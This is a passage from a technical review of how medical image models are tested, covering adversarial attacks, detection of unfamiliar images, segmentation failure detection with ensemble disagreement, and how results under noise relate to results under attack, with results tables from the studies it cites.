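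They also tried targets trained on a tenth of the images. Attacks from random substitutes hardly affected random targets, but the retinal target had an AUROC of only 0.61 before the attack, which left little performance for the attack to reduce.

As a control, this study shuffled each attack's pixel changes to random positions, which kept the size of every change but destroyed the pattern. At the same budget, the shuffled changes left the AUROC within 0.01 of its clean value, while FGSM lowered it to 0.44 on retinas, 0.55 on X-rays and 0.56 on lymph nodes. The pattern therefore caused nearly all of the drop in AUROC.

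On the retinal photographs, PGD lowered the AUROC to 0.56, and FGSM lowered it further. In a white-box test, this would be a warning sign, because PGD should do more damage than FGSM. That rule doesn't apply to transferred attacks, and here PGD probably fitted its changes too closely to the substitute model.

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of at-risk systems to consider private training data and less common designs, alongside explicit defences. These choices can reduce performance on clean images, as the retinal model's clean AUROC was 0.08 lower without pretraining. Private data and less common designs also protect a model only while attackers can't build a close substitute, so a good black-box score is not evidence of white-box robustness.

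### What an attack report must state

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness results are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. Bortsova and colleagues condense a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues ask testers to use adaptive and varied attacks, run sanity checks and publish all parameters. The checklist also includes a precise threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. When Bortsova and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published medical study that had included one.

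A good score is evidence of robustness only to the kinds of change the threat model covers. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* warns that conventional gradient-based attacks alone may underestimate clinically relevant weaknesses, because image generators can make other kinds of plausible changes. Stating the perturbation budget and norm at least lets readers see which changes were tested.

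| What to state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, access and allowed changes | A good score covers only the threat tested |
| The pixel scale, and the budget in grey levels | "ε = 10" or "1/255" can mean very different changes |
| The attack, loss, number and size of steps, restarts and target class | A search that can't use its whole budget makes a model look robust |
| How the model was trained, including its starting weights | Adversarial training explained the gap between 0% and 61% |
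| The number of test images in each class | A constant answer scores 50% in a balanced two-class test |
| The clean score, in the same measure as the attacked score | Without it, low accuracy under attack may just reflect a poor model |
| For black-box tests, the substitute's design, training images and starting weights, and any queries to the target | These choices moved one AUROC from 0.80 to 0.00 |
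| Results at several budgets, including an unlimited one, and with more steps | They show whether the attack was working |

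## Whether flagged images are the ones the model gets wrong

An attack test at least counts wrong answers. Most tests of OOD detection ignore the model's answers, on the assumption that the model fails on unfamiliar images. But a model can read an unfamiliar image correctly, and it can misread a scan that looks just like its training data. Detecting novelty and detecting failure are therefore different tasks, and a perfect detector for one will make mistakes at the other:

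| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | An ordinary liver CT with a correct outline. Both detectors should accept it. | A liver CT from the usual scanner, with part of the liver left out. Only a failure detector should flag it. |
| Unfamiliar image | A bowel polyp, which a surgery model correctly labels "no instrument". Only a novelty detector should flag it. | A slide of healthy lung, which a cancer model labels as a tumour. Both detectors should flag it. |

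*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set detection thresholds, defines a good detector as one that rejects wrong answers and accepts correct ones, wherever the images came from. This definition is based only on the columns of this table.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much the difference matters by simulating a perfect novelty detector. They paired collections of small everyday photographs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and counted how many of two networks' errors the detector would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were instead blurred, brightened, pixelated or attacked, the detector missed a larger share of the errors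 and also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

Even these results overstate the value of novelty detection in a hospital, where unfamiliar images are much rarer than in a benchmark. One of the networks classified 93.7% of familiar images correctly, and no network can correctly classify an image whose class isn't among its outputs. In a test with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, this network would make 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the unfamiliar ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of its errors. If only 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 images would produce about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on unfamiliar ones, and the same detector would catch only 14% of the errors.

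### Do the usual scores measure novelty?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism. It argues that scores taken from a classifier are unreliable measures of novelty, because the classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart.

Uncertainty-based scores, such as softmax confidence and energy, measure how uncertain the model is among its known labels. A familiar image can be ambiguous, so it may be scored as uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and uncertainty scores barely separated these from unfamiliar images (AUROC about 0.6). An unfamiliar image can also get a confident label if it has the features that separate the known classes. Across 14 models, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

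Feature-based scores depend on which features the network has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two groups overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Even when a network has learned useful features, the detector cannot identify them. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC on ImageNet models by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind made other kinds harder to detect.

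They also tested the usual remedies. The largest network they tried, trained on internet-scale data, still left an error of over 5% that no method using its features could remove. Training a model to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy by over 10% on shifted images that it should have classified.

Li, Lu and colleagues use a simple example to show why generative models that estimate an image's probability can fail to detect unfamiliar images, even though they seem to address the question more directly. In the example, familiar images are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones are drawn from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only the large numbers and reaches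 0.92.

Medical results suggest that this criticism applies more to new diseases than to new scanners. Even the best method in Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark was much weaker on new cancer types when the scanner stayed the same.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score may flag a familiar image because the model can't decide between two labels. This is a mistake in OOD detection, but it can help with failure detection because the model may well have mislabeled the image. A score that measures novelty well doesn't necessarily find such errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did relatively poorly at detecting failures.

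### Risk-coverage curves

The best reply to Li, Lu and colleagues comes from work on segmentation, where failure is a matter of degree and a simple count of errors won't do. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, recommend the risk-coverage curve. The tester sorts the scans from safest to riskiest according to the detector, then accepts them one at a time. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and risk is the average error among them, usually 1 minus the Dice score. The area under the curve is

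AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k,

where r₁ is the risk of the scan that the detector ranks safest. Lower is better, and a random order gives, on average, the mean risk of all the scans.

In their example, four scans have risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. In the right order, the running averages are 0.1, 0.3, 0.433 and 0.505, so the AURC is 0.335. Swapping the last two scans raises it only to 0.336, while swapping the first two raises it to 0.435. A rank correlation would be the same for both mistakes, although the second ranks a bad outline as the safest.

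Zenk and colleagues compared detectors on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with COVID-19. Pairwise Dice performed best overall. It averages the Dice overlap across the ten pairs of outlines produced by an ensemble of five networks. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, its AURC was more than 0.1 better than that of a single network's average uncertainty.

The Mahalanobis distance, computed on the segmentation network's features, was the best method tested at recognising shifted scans on most of the datasets, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. This is direct evidence that a ranking of novelty detectors can't be used to rank failure detectors.

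The ranking of methods hardly changed when Zenk and colleagues defined risk by the distance between surfaces instead of by Dice, except that the Mahalanobis distance did better on the COVID-19 scans. This suggests that pairwise Dice did not rank well merely because Dice also defined the risk. A more serious problem is that pairwise Dice missed a failure on one kidney scan, where the ensemble outlined masses outside the kidneys with little disagreement. The kidney scans had no deliberate shift, so this was an error on a familiar kind of image.

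### Measuring the outline instead of the image

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, kept the Mahalanobis distance but changed the features it is calculated from. The first version uses features of the whole MRI scan from DINOv3, a large pretrained network. The second keeps only the features from the region inside the predicted outline. The third uses only the outline's shape, such as its roundness and largest diameter. The last two compare each prediction with correct outlines from the training data.

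The table shows how much higher each score's AURC was than that of a perfect ranking, multiplied by 100 and averaged over hospitals that contributed no training data. The last row shows an established method that aligns each new scan with reference scans.

| Score | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, whole image | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Distance, outlined region | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Distance, shape of the outline | 2.8 | 2.6 |
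| Alignment with reference scans | 2.2 | 1.9 |

On the prostate scans, an unusual outline was a good sign that the model had outlined the prostate badly, while an unusual image was a poor sign of this. Distance-based scores can therefore detect failures if they take the model's output into account. Joham and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for tumours, which have no standard shape.

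They also explain how a novelty score can look like a failure detector. The model's average Dice score, out of 100, was 18 at one of the prostate hospitals and 89 at another. A score that only separates the hospitals will therefore do fairly well if the tester pools all the scans into one ranking, even if it doesn't separate good outlines from bad ones within a hospital. One whole-image score had an excess AURC of 5.5 on the pooled scans but a worse 7.5 within hospitals. Zenk and colleagues also pooled their scans, which should have helped the Mahalanobis distance, so its weak result there is more convincing.

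### A liver model in clinical use

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, studied a model already deployed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The model, an ensemble of five networks, outlines the liver on CT scans. It was trained on 2,840 scans and had a mean Dice score of 0.97 in an earlier evaluation. The test used one routine scan from each of 400 patients in the centre's internal database and 100 patients in an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. They used another 400 patients to set the thresholds.

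Routine scans come without expert outlines, so two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher in interventional radiology graded the model's outlines from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if most of its grades were 3 or lower, meaning that it needed major editing or was unusable. The model failed on 13 internal scans and 5 external ones.

Most of the failures Bennett and colleagues describe involved unusual anatomy. The most common was an outline that left out part of an enlarged left lobe, and others occurred in patients with many cysts or metastases. Internal and external scans had almost identical average grades, 4.47 and 4.49. A detector that perfectly separated external scans from internal ones would have flagged 95 good outlines and missed 13 of the 18 failures.

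Three of the six scores tested use only the model's output probabilities or logits: softmax confidence, temperature-scaled softmax confidence, and energy. The other three use the separate predictions of the five networks in the ensemble: ensemble uncertainty, pairwise Dice, and a new score called Pairwise Surface DSC. The new score is the share of surface points on two networks' outlines that lie within 2 mm of the other outline, averaged over all ten pairs of networks. Ordinary Dice measures volume overlap, so it can stay high for a large organ even when two outlines differ along an edge.

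| Score | AUROC, internal (95% interval) | AUROC, external (95% interval) | Internal failures caught, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.64 (0.45–0.80) | 0.60 (0.31–0.95) | 7 |
| Energy | 0.55 (0.35–0.75) | 0.37 (0.16–0.56) | 4 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.56 (0.36–0.76) | 0.47 (0.19–0.81) | 2 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 0.78 (0.59–0.93) | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 10 |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.91 (0.83–0.97) | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 11 |
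| Pairwise Surface DSC | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) | 13 |

The two test sets held only 18 failures, 13 in one and 5 in the other, so the perfect scores are less certain than they look. Pairwise Surface DSC caught all 18, for a reported sensitivity of 1.00 with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00. That interval comes from resampling the same scans, which can't produce a miss if the original sample had none. By the formula used earlier for noise tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 21% for the set with 13 failures and 45% for the set with 5. Pairwise Surface DSC had higher sensitivity than pairwise Dice, but the difference came from two scans and was not statistically significant (p = 0.50).

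The evidence that ensemble disagreement detects errors better than output scores is stronger, because a much larger test found the same advantage. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) presents a model that outlines 126 structures on CT and MRI. Its test on 500 external scans counted a structure as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7, which gave thousands of failures. Disagreement among five networks detected them with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for a single network's entropy averaged over each structure. Treating small structures as risky gave 0.77 to 0.85, and for one of the two network designs this worked better than entropy. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of structures caught 75% of failures for one design and 81% for the other. None of these scores can flag a structure that the model misses completely, because there is no outline to score. One design missed a structure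 completely 75 times and the other 88 times.

### How many alerts are true

On Bennett and colleagues' internal scans, pairwise Surface DSC had a specificity of 0.88, so it wrongly flagged about 46 of the 387 good outlines. It also flagged the 13 failures, so about 22% of its 59 alerts were correct. On the external scans, about 5 of 27 alerts (19%) were correct.

Checking the 59 flagged outlines saves staff a lot of work if they would otherwise check all 400, but adds work if they would otherwise check none. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) set aside between 26% and 35% of its outlines as too uncertain, and notes that the saving depends on how long it takes to review and correct a flagged outline compared with drawing one by hand.

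Some of the 46 false alarms may have been useful. One of the radiologists, who had seven years of experience, judged about 10% of the internal outlines (roughly 40) to be failures. At least about 25 of the "good" outlines therefore needed major editing in that radiologist's opinion.

The same radiologist alone had labelled the scans used to set the thresholds, and found 52 failures in 400. The sensitivity of Pairwise Surface DSC minus its false-alarm rate was 0.64 on those scans and 0.88 on the internal test scans. This is surprising, because detectors normally do better on the data used to set their thresholds. The majority vote probably left only the more obvious failures. A hospital that applies the stricter standard would probably see results closer to 0.64.

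### Why thresholds need resetting

As with rare diseases, the share of alerts that are true depends on how common the problem is, here the failure rate π:

true share = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π)].

If a detector has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.88, 55% of its alerts are true when the model fails on 13% of scans, but only 8% are true when the model fails on 1%. If the developer improves the model so that it fails on fewer scans, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a larger share of the detector's alerts will be false.

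Bennett and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, a measure known as Youden's J. This rule doesn't account for how common failures are. With 13 failures and 387 good outlines, one missed failure lowers J by as much as 30 false alarms do. With 52 failures and 348 good outlines, it lowers J by only as much as about 7 do. A hospital would do better to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed failure, then choose the threshold that fits its current failure rate. A risk-coverage curve helps with this choice because it gives the average error among accepted scans at every threshold. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that a ranking alone doesn't specify how much a reviewer should see or what fraction of errors would remain unseen.

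Updating the model can also make an old threshold useless. The threshold for Pairwise Surface DSC was 0.0033, which flagged a scan when the networks disagreed on more than about 0.33% of the surface. If a retrained ensemble disagreed on 0.5% of the surface of ordinary livers, the old threshold would flag nearly every scan.

A change of scanner may have a similar effect. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), ensemble disagreement on brain MRI rose by about 23% under a severe simulated bias field and 31% under severe blur, while the Dice score fell only slightly and a single network's confidence barely changed. Disagreement was a better sign of image degradation than confidence, but a fixed threshold on it could flag many images whose outlines were still good.

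Resetting a threshold takes a lot of work because someone has to find new failures. At the internal failure rate of 3.25%, finding 50 failures would require grading about 1,540 scans.

### What novelty detection is still good for

Novelty detection has uses that don't depend on predicting individual errors, such as rejecting invalid input. The model has no right answer for an invalid image, so any correct novelty alert is also a correct failure alert. Disagreement among networks is no substitute, because five chest X-ray models could all give the same confident answer for a knee.

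Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose keeping these checks separate. Their example is a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. One monitor checks whether conditions are within the system's design limits, another looks for images unlike the training data, and a third looks for signs that the model's answer is wrong. Before running any network, a radiology department could do part of the first check from the file header, which normally records the body part and slice thickness.

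Detectors can also be used to monitor drift, a gradual or sudden change in the images a hospital produces. Guérin and colleagues suggest that tracking the share of unfamiliar images over time could reveal a drop in performance, although they treat this as a different problem from judging single images. A weak detector can be good enough for monitoring. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar images and only 10% of images from a new scanner, which makes it almost useless for judging a single scan. Out of 1,400 scans a week, it would normally flag about 70, with a standard deviation of 8. If the new scanner replaced the old one, the weekly count would rise to about 140, far outside the normal range.

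This kind of monitoring can run all the time because it needs no diagnoses or expert outlines. But an alarm wouldn't show that the model had become less accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' study of CT settings, how easily a detector recognised a shift was almost unrelated to how much harm the shift did. After an alarm, the hospital should have experts check a sample of recent scans.

### Testing both kinds of score on the same patients

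It is still unclear whether a novelty score can catch failures that ensemble disagreement misses. A study could test this by computing both scores on consecutive scans from several hospitals, with the model and thresholds fixed in advance. Readers would grade the model's answers without seeing either score. The main comparison would be the share of failures caught when staff review a fixed share of scans, say 15%, chosen by disagreement alone or by disagreement and novelty combined. The testers should calculate this within each hospital, so that a score can't do well just by flagging scans from the difficult sites.

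The study would need far more than 18 failures. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 failures, which would require about 4,300 scans at the liver model's internal failure rate. The study should also include classification models, since the medical comparisons of failure detectors described here all involve segmentation. Members of an ensemble can disagree at thousands of points on an outline but only on a single probability when classifying pneumonia, so disagreement may be less useful for detecting classification failures. Hospitals would have a reason to use the novelty score on individual patients if adding it caught clearly more failures for the same amount of review. Otherwise, they could limit it to rejecting invalid images and monitoring drift.

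## Whether the tests agree with one another

Running every kind of test on every model takes a lot of resources. A developer could skip one test if passing another guaranteed that the model would pass it too. A simple linear model shows how well passing a noise test predicts passing an attack test, and vice versa.

### A linear classifier under noise and under attack

In a linear classifier like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used, an attack that moves every pixel by ε in the most harmful direction moves the score by

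ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If random noise with standard deviation ε alters the pixels instead, the score moves by a random amount with standard deviation

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. The ratio between the two depends only on how the classifier spreads its weights over the pixels. Equal weights on n pixels give √n, the factor of 224 mentioned earlier for a 224-by-224 image. If a single pixel has all the weight, the ratio is 1. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved that for weights in a random direction it approaches about 0.8√n, or 179 here.

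The classifier with equal weights might get an image right but err on 1% of copies with added noise that has a standard deviation of 25.5 grey levels, a tenth of the range. A bell curve has 1% of its area more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the noise causes an error only when it moves the score at least 2.33 times as far as it typically does. An attack of the same size moves the score 224 times as far as noise typically does, so it needs only 25.5 × 2.33/224, or 0.27 grey levels. If the classifier erred on one noisy copy in a million, the attack would need 0.54 grey levels. Cutting the failure rate under noise by a factor of 10,000 therefore only doubles the change that an attack needs.

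Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue that errors in noise and errors under attack are one phenomenon. Their formula for the L2 distance d from an image to its nearest error is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the error rate in noise of standard deviation σ and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, d is 0.23. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. The two tests are thus closely linked, yet a model can easily pass one and fail the other, because they use changes of such different efficiency.

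The ratio of 224 applies to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Franceschi and colleagues also analysed correlated noise, which is closer to what CT reconstruction produces. The ratio shrinks if most of the noise lies in directions to which the classifier responds strongly. In the extreme case of a uniform brightness change, adding ε to every pixel changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights. This change equals the worst case if all the weights have the same sign, and is zero if the positive and negative weights cancel.

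### How far deep networks follow the formula

Deep networks have curved boundaries between classes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must still be about √n times as large in L2 norm as the worst-case change to alter the predicted class of an image with n pixels. The more pixels an image has, the flatter the boundary must be for the proof to hold.

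They checked the theory on four networks of the time by letting an attack search only among combinations of m random directions. The theory predicts that this attack needs a change √(n/m) times the smallest possible one. On average, the measured ratios were within 10% of the prediction, even when m was 1% of n and the ratio was only about ten. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore be dangerous if a small part of it is chosen to fool the model.

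The assumption that the decision boundary is flat can fail, because a noisy copy lies much further from the original image than an attacked one, and the boundary may bend in between. Ford and colleagues found an example in a digit classifier that adversarial training had made more resistant to small attacks but no more resistant to noise.

They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that needs no assumption about the model. If a model errs on a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the original image, so it suggests that an already noisy scan is especially easy to push into an error. In one of their tests, a network trained with noise correctly classified 57% of very noisy photographs, but only 10% after JPEG compression changed them in ways that people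 could hardly see.

### Training for one test and taking another

A direct way to check whether the tests agree is to train a model to pass one and then give it the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *PRBench* with 229 models on everyday images and digits. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The noise columns show the largest random change to any pixel and count only images that the model classified correctly without noise.

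| Training | Clean (%) | Noise up to 0.03 (%) | Noise up to 0.12 (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.00 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.05 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.32 | 99.41 | 85.32 | – |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 49.46 |

The ordinary model passed the mild noise test and failed the attack completely, as the linear formula predicts. Training with uniform noise improved the noise results but not the attack result. Adversarial training improved both. *PRBench* concludes from these results that making a model resistant to attacks also makes it resistant to noise, but not the reverse.

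Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, so "free" overstates the benefit, and the noise columns exclude the images misclassified as a result. Multiplying clean accuracy by accuracy in noise gives a rough share of all images that each model classifies correctly in noise. At a noise level of 0.12, this share is about 80% for both Gaussian and adversarial training. At 0.08, it is about 90% for Gaussian training and 82% for adversarial training. For robustness to noise alone, training with noise therefore works at least as well as adversarial training.

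Noise is also only one kind of corruption. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested ten kinds of change on photographs and scored each by dividing a model's accuracy on altered images by its clean accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD had opposite effects on different changes:

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
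|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Because the mean stayed the same, the researchers concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Training on all ten changes raised the mean to 0.97 but left the score under white-box PGD at 0.01.

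Ford and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since adversarial training improved their average over a standard set of 15 corruptions. Most of this conflict comes from the choice of corruptions. The standard set has three kinds of noise and four of blur, whereas Laugros and colleagues deliberately kept one of each. If they had counted noise three times and blur four times, their mean would have risen from 0.83 to 0.88. The two papers agree on the effects of individual corruptions. For example, in Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

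*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) supports the view that the tests can disagree. On ImageNet, making models resistant to adversarial attacks did not make them resistant to common corruptions, while training against noise improved results on corruptions and slightly improved accuracy under attack.

Contrast is a serious exception for medical models because MRI contrast varies between scanners and protocols, and the display window changes the contrast of a CT image. A developer who assumed that a model was reliable in general because it performed well under attack could miss a weakness that adversarial training had introduced.

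Comparing the tests can also reveal an unreliable attack result. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several published defences that had only masked their gradients, and none did better than an undefended model. If a defence seems to stop PGD but doesn't improve performance in noise, the tester has reason to doubt the attack result. This check can raise a false alarm, as the digit classifier shows.

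### Faint patterns in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause of both kinds of failure in medical models. They call a pattern in an image useful if it helps predict the class. A useful pattern is robust if it still indicates the same class after a small worst-case change, and nonrobust if the change makes it indicate another class. Nonrobust patterns generally look like noise to a person.

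To find out how much a model can learn from nonrobust patterns alone, they built a special training set:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a medical dataset.
2. For every training image that it classified correctly, they picked a class at random and used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to make the network answer with that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the random class. To a specialist, the result would look like an ordinary image with an arbitrary label.
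4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The visible anatomy no longer matched the labels, so the new network could beat guessing only by learning the faint patterns that PGD had introduced. Its balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the nine tissue classes of PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. These patterns evidently carry information about the diagnosis, although no clinician would recognise them.

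Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to avoid such patterns, using a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which adds a penalty when a model's predictions for an image and its attacked version differ. They then tested all the networks on clean images, on the *MedMNIST-C* corruptions, and under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The table shows balanced accuracy on two of the five tasks.

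| Task and test | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55 | 76.08 |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| PathMNIST, AutoAttack | 0.00 | 57.45 |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72 | 60.90 |
| OctMNIST, AutoAttack | 0.00 | 59.00 |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks were 57% to 74% accurate, while the others fell to almost zero.

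These results suggest that attacks and corruptions destroy some of the same faint patterns. The networks that had learned only nonrobust patterns lost accuracy under corruption much as the ordinary networks did, and Mouton and colleagues believe that reliance on those patterns explains both losses. PneumoniaMNIST fits this explanation less well, because the network with only nonrobust patterns still did well on its corrupted images. A pattern that a small attack can reverse may therefore survive blur or noise.

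The adversarially trained PathMNIST network also scored almost 12 points lower under corruptions than under the strongest attack. This is possible because the attack could change each pixel by at most four grey levels, and corruptions often change pixels by much more.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single convolutional design on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and that they used artificial corruptions instead of images from other hospitals. They also note that training on corrupted images, which they didn't do, might have narrowed the gap.

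That last limit matters because the ordinary networks did so poorly on corrupted images. OctMNIST has four classes, so 27.72% is little better than guessing. The ordinary networks that Di Salvo and colleagues tested averaged 56 to 72% on corrupted images, though on a wider range of datasets and with larger images. Adversarial training might improve much less on a stronger baseline. Averages over all corruptions also can't show whether performance on contrast corruptions got worse, as it did on photographs. And in the chest X-ray study described earlier, conventional adversarial training lowered performance on outside images, so a gain on simulated corruptions may not carry over to a new hospital.

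Image size affects the comparison too. For a linear classifier with equal weights, the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's effect is 32 for a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and 224 for one of 224 by 224. The gap between the two tests may therefore be wider at the image sizes hospitals use.

### Do the tests rank models in the same order?

A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether the same one comes out on top in each test. The four small models that Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested on seven datasets had these average ranks, where 1 is best:

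| Model | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

The order is identical for clean and corrupted images, and ABMIL moves from third to first under PGD. Average ranks can hide disagreement on individual datasets, however. Ranking the four models separately on each dataset, from the scores that Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero published, gives a clearer picture:

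| Pair of tests | Datasets with the same best model, of 7 | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and corruptions | 6 | 0.86 |
| FGSM and PGD | 5 | 0.63 |
| Corruptions and FGSM | 2 | 0.37 |
| Corruptions and PGD | 2 | 0.34 |
| Clean and FGSM | 1 | 0.23 |
| Clean and PGD | 2 | 0.17 |

With four models, one picked at random would be the best under attack on about 1.75 of the seven datasets on average. The best model on clean or corrupted images was therefore no more likely than a random pick to be the best under attack.

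The tests may still measure related things, because all four models did so badly under attack that small differences decided their order. On OCTMNIST under PGD, three of them scored between 0.008 and 0.011, with standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.007 between training runs. Rankings based on such small differences would be unstable even if the underlying qualities were closely related. None of the models had adversarial training, so the attack tests mainly measured how badly each one failed.

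Mild corruptions can also explain why the models ranked similarly on clean and corrupted images. The models kept most of their clean performance, which left little room for the order to change. In the *MedMNIST-C* benchmark, where the losses were larger, the order did change.

Even two corruption tests can differ in how they compare the same models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on bowel tissue, ResNet-50 was 6 points more robust than ResNet-18 to defocus, but the two were practically equal under changes in colour saturation.

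### Do OOD detectors notice attacked images?

A model that fails under attack could still be safe if a detector flagged the attacked images, but OOD detectors that use the model's confidence are poorly suited to this. They treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The white-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues raised average confidence to 100%, so such a detector would rate the attacked images as highly familiar.

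Detectors that use a model's features are more promising. In 2019, Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on attacked retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest AUROC across the three datasets and four attacks, which included FGSM and PGD.

| What the detector used | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.993 | 1.000 |
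| Deep features | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Quantised deep features | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.648 | 0.996 |

Kernel density measures how closely the network's outputs for an image resemble its outputs for training images in the same class. The deep-feature detector is a set of decision trees that takes the output of the network's second-to-last layer as input. The weakest result was an AUROC of 0.648, for FGSM on skin images. Ma and colleagues report that comparable detectors often had AUROCs below 0.80 against some of these attacks on everyday photographs. They attribute the difference to the simpler features of medical images, which make the distortion from an attack easier to detect.

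These detectors learned from labelled examples of attacked images, whereas an OOD detector in the usual sense has to work from familiar images alone. The kernel density result comes closest to that standard. The method reduces each image to a single number, so training on attacked images could teach the detector little more than whether to flag high or low values.

Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the others, and the AUROC was 1.000 in every case. They used the same underlying images for training and testing, so the test is less demanding than it appears. On skin images, the detector scored higher on new attacks than it had in the main experiment on attacks it was trained on, which suggests that reusing the images inflated the result.

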